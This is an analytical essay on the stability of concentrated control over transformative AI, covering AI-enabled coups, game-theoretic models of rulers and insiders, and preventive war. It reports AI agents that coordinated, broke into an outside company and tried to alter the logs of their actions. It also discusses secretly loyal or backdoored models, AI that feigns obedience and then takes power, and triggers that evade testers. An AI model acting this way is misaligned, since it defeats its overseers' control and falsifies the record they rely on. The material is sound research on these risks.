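# Power struggles and stability under concentrated control of transformative AI

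## What concentrated control of AI would consist of

Concentrated control of transformative AI is a hypothetical situation in which one person, small group or state directs the leading AI systems, the computing power they run on and the military capacity they provide. Transformative AI, which does not yet exist, means AI able to do most economically and militarily important work, with effects on society as large as those of the industrial revolution. Such control matters because every ruler and owner so far has needed other people's help, and it would remove that need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Employees can resign, leak, strike or refuse an order, but an AI workforce might do the same work without anyone having to win its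 consent.

Keeping such control is a separate problem from acquiring it. Rule is stable if it lasts, passes to a successor without violence and faces no serious armed or institutional challenge. These conditions don't measure how good the rule is, so a cruel regime can be stable and a decent one unstable. Past rulers have depended on an inner circle, the people whose cooperation a ruler needs and who could remove the ruler if they acted together. A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state or its armed forces to take executive power. This definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions and a board's dismissal of a chief executive.

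### The three assets and who might hold them

The leading AI models are stored as files containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, though not the staff and methods that will produce its successor. Computing power is far harder to steal or hide. It sits in buildings that are visible on satellite images, and the largest of them can draw more electricity than San Diego. Computing power determines how many copies of a model can run at once and how quickly a developer can train the next one. Military capacity covers armed forces and weapons, the command systems that direct them, and the ability to attack other people's computers.

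Governments hold nearly all military capacity, and the main exception is cyber attack. OpenAI's November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to InfoCity's Russian-language news report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI has tightened its filters on dangerous requests from customers, so the company itself decides who may use the full capability.

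Owning AI systems doesn't guarantee the ability to direct them, so concentrated control also rests on the large assumption that the holder's systems will obey. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal AI agents to work on cyber evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

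The possible holders start with different powers. The head of an AI company has the models and the people who build them. A head of state has lawful command of the armed forces and legal power over companies. Military commanders have direct authority over troops and any AI the forces use, but they do not normally own the models or the data centres. A holder of AI might obtain force through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses military AI in place of soldiers.

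A coalition could pool all three assets, but it would have to trust its own members. 80,000 Hours illustrates this difficulty with an invented scenario in which the US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. A company called Apex takes three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2035 Apex's executives are strong enough to seize the council, but they don't need to because their systems already draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The scenario shows how a partner with a minority of the votes could come to hold most of the power, though it is not evidence that this would happen.

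### Why a lead in AI does not secure the rest

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, considers who would end up ruling if a project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The most obvious arrangement would let the project's governing board make the final decision about what the AI obeys. If the AGI then improves AI so fast that superintelligence follows, the project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. MacAskill calls this scenario speculative. Its likelihood depends on how fast AI improves,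 how long the improvement continues and how much the project can do without outsiders.

Whether a project becomes a de facto world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its government starts with far greater force, can monitor the company, and can seize it, or threaten to, once the company is clearly growing more powerful. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could check it by threatening war, or by withholding components needed for chip-making, until they gained access to the model weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to check because it would have more force, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

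This ranking is persuasive about starting positions but less persuasive about how events would unfold. A government can step in only if it notices while its forces still outmatch any the company could field. It also needs surveillance and military capabilities that do not depend on the company it intends to seize. Fast AI progress leaves less time to notice, and ministries and armies could lose that independence by routinely buying AI from the leading developers. The disputes between AI companies and governments since 2023 bear on both points.

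If a state seized a company's AI systems, some particular president, minister or general would then direct them, and the contest between company and state would become a contest within the state. Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Forethought warns that a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or start ignoring them once AGI exists. The note's preferred remedy is a project under several democratic governments, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it.

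### How far the present is from such control

No company has held the lead among AI models for long since early 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models successively held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks. That count overstates the turnover among companies, because a developer sometimes overtakes one of its own models, as OpenAI did when o1 passed o1-mini in December 2024. It also includes changes of leader where the rise in score was within the margin of error. Globaia, whose dashboard draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one laboratory to another.

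The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggests how long an advantage stays exclusive. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed by four months on average between January and late May 2026. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up once its score is statistically hard to tell from the closed model's. If its score must be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The true gap is probably wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems. Unreleased systems are the greater worry for concentrated control, since they would not appear in any public ranking. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a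 range of four to 14.

Computing power is more concentrated than model quality. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The companies that own computing power are often not the ones that use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. The estimates below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), are for December 2025 and are measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

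| Developer | Computing power in use (median) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | mainly its own data centres |

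Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share was about 10% to 15% of the world's working supply, and that all five developers together probably used less than half.

The largest sites have several owners too. Epoch AI's database puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by a site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses (1,037), Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene (824), Meta's Prometheus (676) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636). The order at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), in its edition of 6 November, gives Colossus 2 only 946 megawatts and places New Carlisle first, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and that different companies have held it. China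 is well behind on this measure. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Some AI companies rent computing capacity from competitors. SpaceX, for example, leases part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A competitor could in principle cut off a company that rents from it, so a company with the best model may still lack secure access to the machines that run it.

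The automation of AI research itself could upset this distribution. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision reached 26% in August 2026, up from 1% earlier in the year. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and Chan and colleagues, who cite them, include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. Human researchers still do better on some tasks. Chan and colleagues mention debugging problems at OpenAI that GPT-6 cannot solve but experienced staff can, in hours or days.

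One concern is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI does better AI research and years of progress happen in months or less. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress down. At exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it speeds up. Central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Possible obstacles include a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

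If AI progressed at ten times its present pace, a rival repeating the leader's path seven weeks later would trail by about 70 weeks of progress at today's rate, and one four months behind would trail by more than three years of it. Nobody knows whether a gap of that size would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Chan and colleagues give reasons for doubt: AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, experiments and supply chains take time, and the technology may spread to others or favour defence. Still, the frequent changes of leader since 2024 are reassuring only if progress stays near its present pace.

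### Insiders, rivals and the population

The stability of concentrated control would depend on the people around the ruler, outside rivals and the population. The ministers, executives, officers and engineers around the ruler might accept their positions, or some might try to take over, especially when the ruler weakens or dies. Rivals might submit, arm, look for allies, sabotage data centres or attack before the ruler's lead grew. 80,000 Hours argues that governments currently have a material interest in their citizens' welfare, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. That interest would weaken if AI companies supplied most of a state's revenue. People without work would lose a way to put pressure on the government, and they might also lose their reasons for cooperating with it.

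A regime can be secure against one of these dangers and exposed to another. If a president's guards and police were machines that obeyed only the president, no colonel could recruit them for a coup and a crowd could do little against them. But a foreign state could still bomb the data centres, and the president's death might leave several claimants fighting over the right to give the machines orders. A state that had disarmed every foreign rival would be safe from bombing, but its leaders would have more power to fight over.

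Precautions against one danger can also increase another. Restricting access to model weights to a handful of people protects the weights from foreign spies, but it also gives those people the means to exclude everyone else. A government that combines all its AI work into one national project may strengthen its control at home but alarm its neighbours. Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to make excluded countries more willing to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. It therefore wants those countries to receive large benefits and credible promises that their sovereignty is safe.

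Nobody has observed a ruler with these assets, so all the evidence is indirect. It consists of formal theory about rulers, rivals and workers; records of how past rulers fell and how states treated a dominant power; statistical studies of job loss, state income, surveillance and unrest; strategy games and simulated crises; and reports of recent fights over AI companies. Most of this evidence comes from a world in which rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a need that transformative AI might end.

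## Theory of the ruler and the inner circle

Theorists disagree about what would happen if AI ended a ruler's need for other people's help. Some think nobody could remove such a ruler, while others expect people to fight over who gives the AI its orders.

### Replacing human supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument that AI could free a ruler from needing human supporters. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They give three reasons why such AI would make coups easier, even in established democracies.

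First, the head of an institution could make its AI workforce personally loyal to them. Unlike an officer's loyalty, which has to be earned and kept, a machine's depends on its design. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by default, because military and government systems would face close scrutiny, but they worry that urgency could override it. In one of their scenarios, a government under threat from a rival power rushes robots into service after training them to follow both the law and the head of state. The robots carry out some illegal orders because nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict.

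Second, an AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the law while advancing one person's interests. The paper identifies the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk here. AI systems will help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without any employee knowing. Third, a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems. The paper estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if the software were as efficient as the human brain, and one person might set all of them to work on taking power. That person might not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

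These arguments are mainly about how someone might gain power, but the first also applies to keeping it. A ruler with loyal machines could replace striking workers, and then even the people who had helped with the coup. Forethought expects such a ruler to have a more stable hold on power than any previous ruler. The other two arguments give a ruler less reason to feel secure, because secret loyalties in the army's robots would threaten whoever relied on those robots, and sole access to the best systems protects only the person who has it.

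### What ended past regimes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. They claim that this would be feasible but say little about how likely it is. As part of their case, they list four things that have made governments unstable and give reasons why each might stop mattering.

The first threat to a regime is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreign prosperity can also weaken a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. AGI alone would not remove the danger from abroad, but a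 world government or another institution that left no independent state outside it would.

The second cause is ageing and death, since a new leader may want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when Finnveden et al. cited it, found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Both can be true, because a successor can transform a regime's policies even if most dictators fall before they grow old. AGI might speed up medicine enough to end ageing. Even if it did not, AI systems with the ruler's goals would not age, and with copies in many places they would survive any single accident or assassination.

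New technology and social change can also undermine a regime's values. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any invention would let a powerless group overtake an institution that could already make as many loyal AI workers as it wanted. This source of change would also disappear once people had invented all the major technologies.

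The last cause is internal rebellion, which takes two forms. In the first, the army or security service rebels or stands aside while others do. A regime that ran on loyal machines would have no such supporters to lose. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal, which becomes implausible if the regime is far stronger than its population.

*AGI and Lock-in* treats it as solid that an institution could store its goals without error and that a dominant one could defend itself. The weakest step, by the paper's own account, is the claim that people can build AI that has the intended goals and keeps them as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI values turn out the same way, new experience might shift them. An institution could respond by resetting its systems to an earlier tested state, letting several copies vote on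 each decision, or using less experienced copies to supervise more experienced ones. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress. The paper judges it more likely than not that such measures would work, but cannot rule out every source of drift.

*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and this assumption matters more for power struggles. Such an institution can prohibit rival AI systems, so it can use slow and expensive methods to make its own systems safe. It can also start with enough stability for a few decades and improve from there. A ruler who still has competitors has neither the time nor the freedom to do this. The paper therefore gives good reasons why a power struggle might stay settled once someone has won it, but much weaker reasons to expect that anyone could win.

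### Bargains that depend on the threat of rebellion

Svolik (2012) divides a dictator's problems into controlling the population and sharing power with the elite who help to rule it. Sharing power is hard because no higher authority can enforce agreements between the dictator and the elite. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) describes a dictator who can use the position to gain power at the allies' expense, and allies who can deter this only by threatening a coup. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while that threat is credible, and established once the dictator has gathered too much power for the allies to threaten.

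Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, turn this idea into a formal model. A ruler holds a share λ of all the power in a country, and many local notables hold the rest. Governing requires a share κ, which is more than half. A ruler with less than κ has to recruit allies who together hold the missing κ − λ. If enough of those allies defect to a challenger, they and the notables outside the government can reach κ without the ruler. The fraction of allies who must defect is

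ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

Suppose governing requires 60% of all power. A ruler who holds 10% falls if 40% of the allies defect. A ruler who holds 30% needs fewer allies and falls only if two-thirds of them defect.

Each ally decides whether to rebel by comparing what the ruler pays, *b*, and the punishment for a failed rebellion, *r*, with an estimate of what the challenger would pay. These estimates differ slightly because plotters have to communicate in secret. Boix and Svolik show that an ally rebels when the estimate exceeds ρ(*r* + *b*), where ρ is higher for a stronger ruler. If the payment and the punishment are both worth 1, the weaker ruler's allies rebel when their estimate is above 0.8, and the stronger ruler's allies rebel when it is above 1.33.

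In this model, a force of loyal machines would raise λ. With the same 60% threshold, a ruler whose own share passed 60% could dismiss every ally, the situation Forethought describes. Boix and Svolik leave the range between 40% and 60% out of their analysis. In that range, the ruler would still need allies to govern. The allies could bring the government to a halt, but they could not form their own because no coalition could reach 60% without the ruler.

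The transition to full automation may be less stable than full automation itself. As rebellion becomes harder, a ruler gains more by cheating the allies of their share. Boix and Svolik predict that if the bargain breaks down while the ruler still needs support, the allies will stay only until a better challenger appears, and leaders will change often. A ruler who had automated half the army might therefore be in more danger than one who had automated none or all of it. This inference comes from a model that does not include AI, and it assumes that the ruler breaks promises while still depending on the allies, whereas a patient ruler would keep giving them their share until no human units remained.

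Boix and Svolik use Stalin's Politburo, the Soviet Union's main decision-making committee, to illustrate what happens when a ruler no longer needs allies. By the end of the purges of 1936–38, Stalin could rule alone. The committee's formal rules stayed the same, but he chose who attended its meetings and often held them late at night, with no record. When poor health kept him away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, his colleagues met formally about 40 times a year and set up committees with clear rules. Collective leadership returned after his death in 1953. The case fits the theory, but Boix and Svolik chose it as an illustration. It also shows that a ruler's complete dominance over an inner circle can end when his health fails. Machines would change that only if they kept obeying someone after the ruler died.

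### Guards who could remove the ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove that ruler, while a weaker force leaves the ruler exposed to rebels and invaders. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Some regimes have partly solved this problem. Meng and Paine observe in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebellion typically last a very long time. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win battles, and years of fighting together make later promises to share power believable. A ruler who bought an army of machines from a supplier would have no such history with the people who made it.

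Robots have no grievances about pay and no ambition to replace their general, but people still have to build them, update their software, guard the system used to command them and repair the data centres they depend on. The ruler's dilemma then concerns these people instead of soldiers. There are probably fewer of them than there are officers in a modern army, so the ruler can watch each one more closely, but each may be able to do more damage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an engineer or an outside hacker could insert a backdoor, a hidden way of taking control.

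Supporters of a race to build superintelligence assume that it would give a state a decisive military advantage over all others. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that, if so, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a successful coup "far more likely". Their later essay in AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), adds that these people would outmatch the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the police, so one corrupt official or one sophisticated hack could turn the United States into an autocracy. Amadori and colleagues, who cite that essay, use the phrase "snap coups" for the same danger, that whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority.

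These three publications make the same argument, so their agreement adds little support for it. The argument also depends on superintelligence providing a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman assume in order to criticise the case for racing but don't try to show. If AI gave only a large advantage, a person who seized control of it would still have to defeat soldiers, police and officials who refused to accept the change.

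Even if sudden coups were possible, they need not be frequent. Their frequency would depend on how easily someone could seize control again after the first coup. A usurper who took control using a stolen password or a hidden backdoor would know about that weakness and have good reason to remove it, so one coup might lead to a long period of stable rule. But if each generation of AI introduced new weaknesses, each new ruler would also be at risk of a coup.

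Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Such a system could protect an elected president from a usurper, but it would also restrain the president, so an autocrat would probably not want it. An autocrat could instead have machines obey whoever holds a certain office, but then anyone who captured the office would control them. If the machines obeyed a named person, they would have no one to obey after that person died, unless the ruler had named an heir, who would then have a motive to remove the ruler early.

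### Checking whether the machines are loyal

If a ruler could prove that every machine was loyal, the guardianship dilemma would largely disappear, because even a very strong army would never turn against the ruler. An AI system's loyalty is easier to check than a general's because engineers can copy the system, run it in thousands of simulated crises and examine its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could stage a fake coup to see whether the system reports it. The institution could also look inside the system for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is being tested, which would suggest that it intends to behave differently outside a test. Finally, it could return the system to a tested state after every task.

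The same paper describes the limits of these methods. A disloyal system might wait for a signal that it can recognise but testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of a certain very large number. Finding the factors may be beyond any tester, but the system could check them instantly. Only an inspection of the system's internal workings could then reveal the plan, and nobody knows how far people will be able to interpret advanced AI. The paper considers it more likely than not that an institution could eventually make its systems highly transparent if it selected them partly for this and accepted large sacrifices. It also favours testers at least as capable as the system under test, which is easy to arrange in an institution that has stopped improving its AI but hard in one that has to keep up with rivals.

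Forethought is more worried about the near term. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them, though only as demonstrations. Davidson et al. expect secret loyalties to be especially hard to detect when the company that builds the AI is technically far ahead of the people who inspect it. A head of state who depended on one leading company would face this problem, as would the company's chief executive if only a few engineers understood its newest system.

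The ruler also has to trust the inspection, and few rulers could judge the results of such tests without help. They would rely on engineers, who might be part of a plot, or on other AI systems, which somebody also had to build and check. Hiring several independent teams would help, because a traitor in one team would have to fool the others. Forethought recommends independent audits and several suppliers for military AI to protect democracies, and an autocrat could use both. But a ruler who depends on the honesty of several teams has an inner circle again, made up of auditors instead of generals. They could remove the ruler if they agreed to certify a disloyal system.

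Verification could therefore greatly reduce the dilemma but not end it. A ruler needs only enough confidence to deter plotters who are unsure whether their own backdoor will work. The worst case is a ruler who is wrongly confident. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to obey, and that the coup might succeed at first, until the AI took power for itself.

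### An insider's decision

A simple calculation shows how AI could push an insider in opposite directions. Let *V* be the value of controlling the whole system and *s* the share of it that the insider receives for staying loyal. A coup succeeds with probability *p*, and failure costs the insider a penalty *L*. If money and power are worth the same to the insider at every level, rebellion pays when

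*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *sV*.

Solving for *p* gives the chance of success above which the insider should rebel:

*p* > (*sV* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*).

If an insider receives 10% of a prize worth 100, would gain the whole prize in a successful coup, and would end up with −50 in a failed one, rebellion has a higher expected payoff than loyalty only when its chance of success is above 40%. If transformative AI makes the prize worth 1,000 and changes nothing else, that threshold falls to about 14%.

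| Case | Prize | Loyal share | Penalty | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 100 | 10% | 50 | 40% |
| Larger prize | 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 14% |
| Larger prize, larger penalty | 1,000 | 10% | 500 | 40% |
| Larger prize, larger share | 1,000 | 37% | 50 | 40% |
| Larger prize, insider expects to lose the share | 1,000 | 0% | 50 | 5% |

The ruler could restore the original 40% by making the penalty ten times as large, but punishment can only get so much worse for someone who already risks death. The ruler could instead pay the insider more, but this would take 37% of the prize, and paying three insiders that much would take more than the whole prize.

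The last row shows a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. A ruler may sincerely promise an engineer 10% for life, but once AI can do the engineer's job, the ruler will no longer need to pay, and the engineer can foresee this. An insider who expects dismissal has little to lose by rebelling, and has to act while the ruler still depends on human help.

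Better monitoring has the opposite effect because it lowers the actual chance of success. Suppose that before transformative AI a coup had a 30% chance of success and the insider required 40% to rebel, so the insider stayed loyal. If the prize then grows to 1,000 and surveillance cuts the chance of success to 20%, the insider rebels. If surveillance cuts it to 10%, the insider stays loyal. The net effect is therefore undetermined, because it depends on whether the actual chance ends up above or below the required one. The required chance can be calculated from assumed values for the prize, share and penalty, but nobody has measured the actual chance for a state that runs on transformative AI.

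An average would not settle the question either, because a coup needs only one official with a high chance of success. Monitoring might reduce an ordinary minister's chance almost to zero and still leave a high chance for the official who runs the monitoring.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Most people would not value a prize of 1,000 ten times as much as a prize of 100, so the larger prize may tempt them less than the calculation implies. Fear, conscience and belief in the regime also keep people loyal. But the formula understates the risk of staying loyal. In Boix and Svolik's model, allies who back the ruler get nothing if the rebellion succeeds. On that assumption, if the coup will go ahead with the same chance of success whether or not this insider joins, the insider should join once that chance reaches 37.5% instead of 40% with the small prize, and 13% instead of 14% with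 the large one. These changes are modest, but a rumour that others are about to defect could raise the perceived chance of success for everyone at once.

### Joint control

When several people share control, rather than one person ruling, a contest can start without anyone dying or weakening, because each member already holds part of the power. But each member also has more to lose than a typical insider. If five people share the prize of 1,000 equally, each needs about a 24% chance of success for a solo coup to be worthwhile, compared with 14% for the insider who receives a tenth. With two equal partners, each needs 52%. Equal shares still do not guarantee peace, because a partner is also likely to have a better chance of winning than an employee would.

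In Boix and Svolik's model, a council can stabilize such an arrangement. The ruler pays allies a share *m* of the benefits of office, which are available only in good years, with probability π. Without a council, the allies cannot tell whether the year was bad or the ruler is lying, so they have to threaten rebellion whenever they go unpaid. Some honest rulers then fall after a bad year, which makes honesty less worthwhile for all rulers. A council that sees the accounts removes the suspicion that the ruler is lying.

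How much a council helps depends on φ, the chance that a rebellion would succeed if the ruler cheated. The ruler keeps the bargain only if patient enough, and patience is measured by δ, the value today of one unit of benefit received in the next period. δ must be at least *m* / (*m* + φ(π − *m*)) without a council and *m* / (*m* + πφ(1 − *m*)) with one, where *m* is the allies' share and π is the chance of a good year. If allies receive 40% and three years in five are good, a 50% chance of successful rebellion puts these minimums at 0.80 without a council and 0.69 with one. If the chance of success is only 10%, they rise to 0.95 and 0.92. As the chance approaches zero, both approach 1, so no council can make a ruler share.

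Mexico's history gives some support to the idea that institutions can end repeated power struggles. The country had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, roughly one every nine months. After a single ruling party formed in 1929, a new president took power without violence every six years. The party could do this because rival leaders were each strong enough that excluding any of them would have hurt the rest. Partners in an AI project would keep this strength only if each retained something the others needed, such as chips, military bases or a share of access to the system.

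AI might also give the partners an independent authority to enforce their agreements, which dictators and their allies have never had. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and then give those systems the military means to enforce it. Every partner would have to be able to check that the systems hold the agreed goals, and trust the others not to seize control during construction. Partners with weaker technical staff would have to rely more on trust. The partners would also have to agree on terms they could live with for a long time, because systems that prevented a cheat from changing the bargain would also make it hard to change for good reasons.

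The voting rule could itself start a power struggle. If any three of five partners can command the machines, three of them can expel the other two without violence and raise their own shares from 20% to 33%. Fear of being expelled next might stop them, but only if they expect the remaining partners to turn on one another. Requiring all five to agree would protect every partner, but it would also let any one of them block a decision, including the response to an attack. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board's formal majority was not enough while the work still depended on people, but it might have been if machines that obeyed the vote had done the work.

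## Theory of attacks on a rising rival

An engineer who expects AI to take over their job has reason to move against the ruler while the ruler still needs engineers. A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a similar reason to fight early. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the odds. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that governments hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, here between states rather than between a ruler and an ally. A rising state can promise to leave its neighbour alone, but the neighbour knows that nobody can enforce the promise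 once that state has grown strong. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other, so better intelligence and franker diplomacy would not prevent it.

### A worked example

Suppose two states share something that yields a value of 1 each year, and both value each year at δ times the year before. If δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p* and a war next year with probability *p*′. War destroys a share *d* of all future value, and the winner keeps the rest.

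If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ). If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole year's value, 1. Next year the rival will offer only as much as the weakened state could expect from fighting, *p*′(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ). Attacking is therefore better if

(1 − *d*)(*p* − δ*p*′) > 1 − δ.

The table applies this to a state that has an even chance of winning today.

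| Chance of winning next year | Share of value war destroys | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 4.00 | 1.72 | attack |
| 45% | 20% | 4.00 | 4.24 | wait |
| 10% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.18 | wait |

The attack in the first row is wasteful for both sides. Without a war there is 10 to share, so an even split would give each state 5, while each can expect only 4 from fighting. The rising state would agree to that split today, but next year it could cut the other state's share to 0.8, and the other state would have no good way to resist. To prevent the attack, the rising state would have to hand over everything this year and guarantee the other state a third of everything afterwards.

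A state may attack even if it is not sure that it will decline. If war destroys a fifth of future value, and the state's chance of winning will either stay at 50% or fall to 10%, it attacks once it thinks the fall is more than about 21% likely. In the last row, where war destroys four-fifths of future value, as a nuclear war might, the state waits even if it is certain that it will decline.

That last result is less reassuring if power shifts quickly, because the rival has less time to offer concessions before it becomes dominant. If it needed three months instead of a year, the declining state would attack unless war destroyed about 94% of future value, assuming the same yearly discounting. A sudden acceleration of AI research, a possibility that Chan and colleagues examine, could therefore make even a very destructive war tempting.

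The example rests on strong assumptions. There are only two states, they know each other's strength, power shifts once, and a war settles the dispute permanently. The rising state always uses its new strength to take as much as it can. The declining state cares only about its average outcome and regards losing a nuclear war as no worse than losing everything peacefully, a view few governments would share. Perhaps the most important assumption for AI is that an attack ends the rival's rise. Bombing data centres might only delay it, and a state that gained a year by going to war might face the same choice again, against an angrier opponent.

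### When leaders would choose to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses three scenarios to examine whether AGI would create this kind of pressure. Its framework has four variables, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of possible preventive measures, the cost of those measures, and whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. The worked example includes versions of the first three but omits the fourth, because it assumes that the rising state is hostile. In practice hostility matters a great deal; Canada, for example, has never considered bombing American laboratories to keep the United States from getting stronger.

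Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework suggests this is because an attack looks attractive only if leaders hold several beliefs at once. They must expect AGI to shift power greatly, fear that a hostile rival will exploit the shift, and think that force would prevent this without unacceptable consequences. The pressure to attack is greatest if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Many governments could hold one or two of these beliefs but not all of them. However, the beliefs tend to occur together, since someone convinced that AGI will decide the balance of power is likely to think that being second would be a lasting disaster.

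According to the same analysis, an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one, so the dominant state is a possible attacker as well as a target. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, which its rivals could only guess. It might also have better weapons and so expect to lose less in a war. And it would be the declining state in the worked example, since a rival's AGI would end its advantage.

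Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether people who advise governments should fully inform policymakers about how powerful AI could become or mostly avoid the subject. Leaders who take AGI seriously may prepare for it sensibly, but they also acquire the beliefs that make an attack more likely.

### Shifts that a rival cannot observe

Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as something that happens to states. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to arm, and that a rival can deter such a decision by threatening war. If states can see each other arming, none of them starts, and peace holds. War becomes possible when a state can arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact, because its rival may then attack on suspicion alone.

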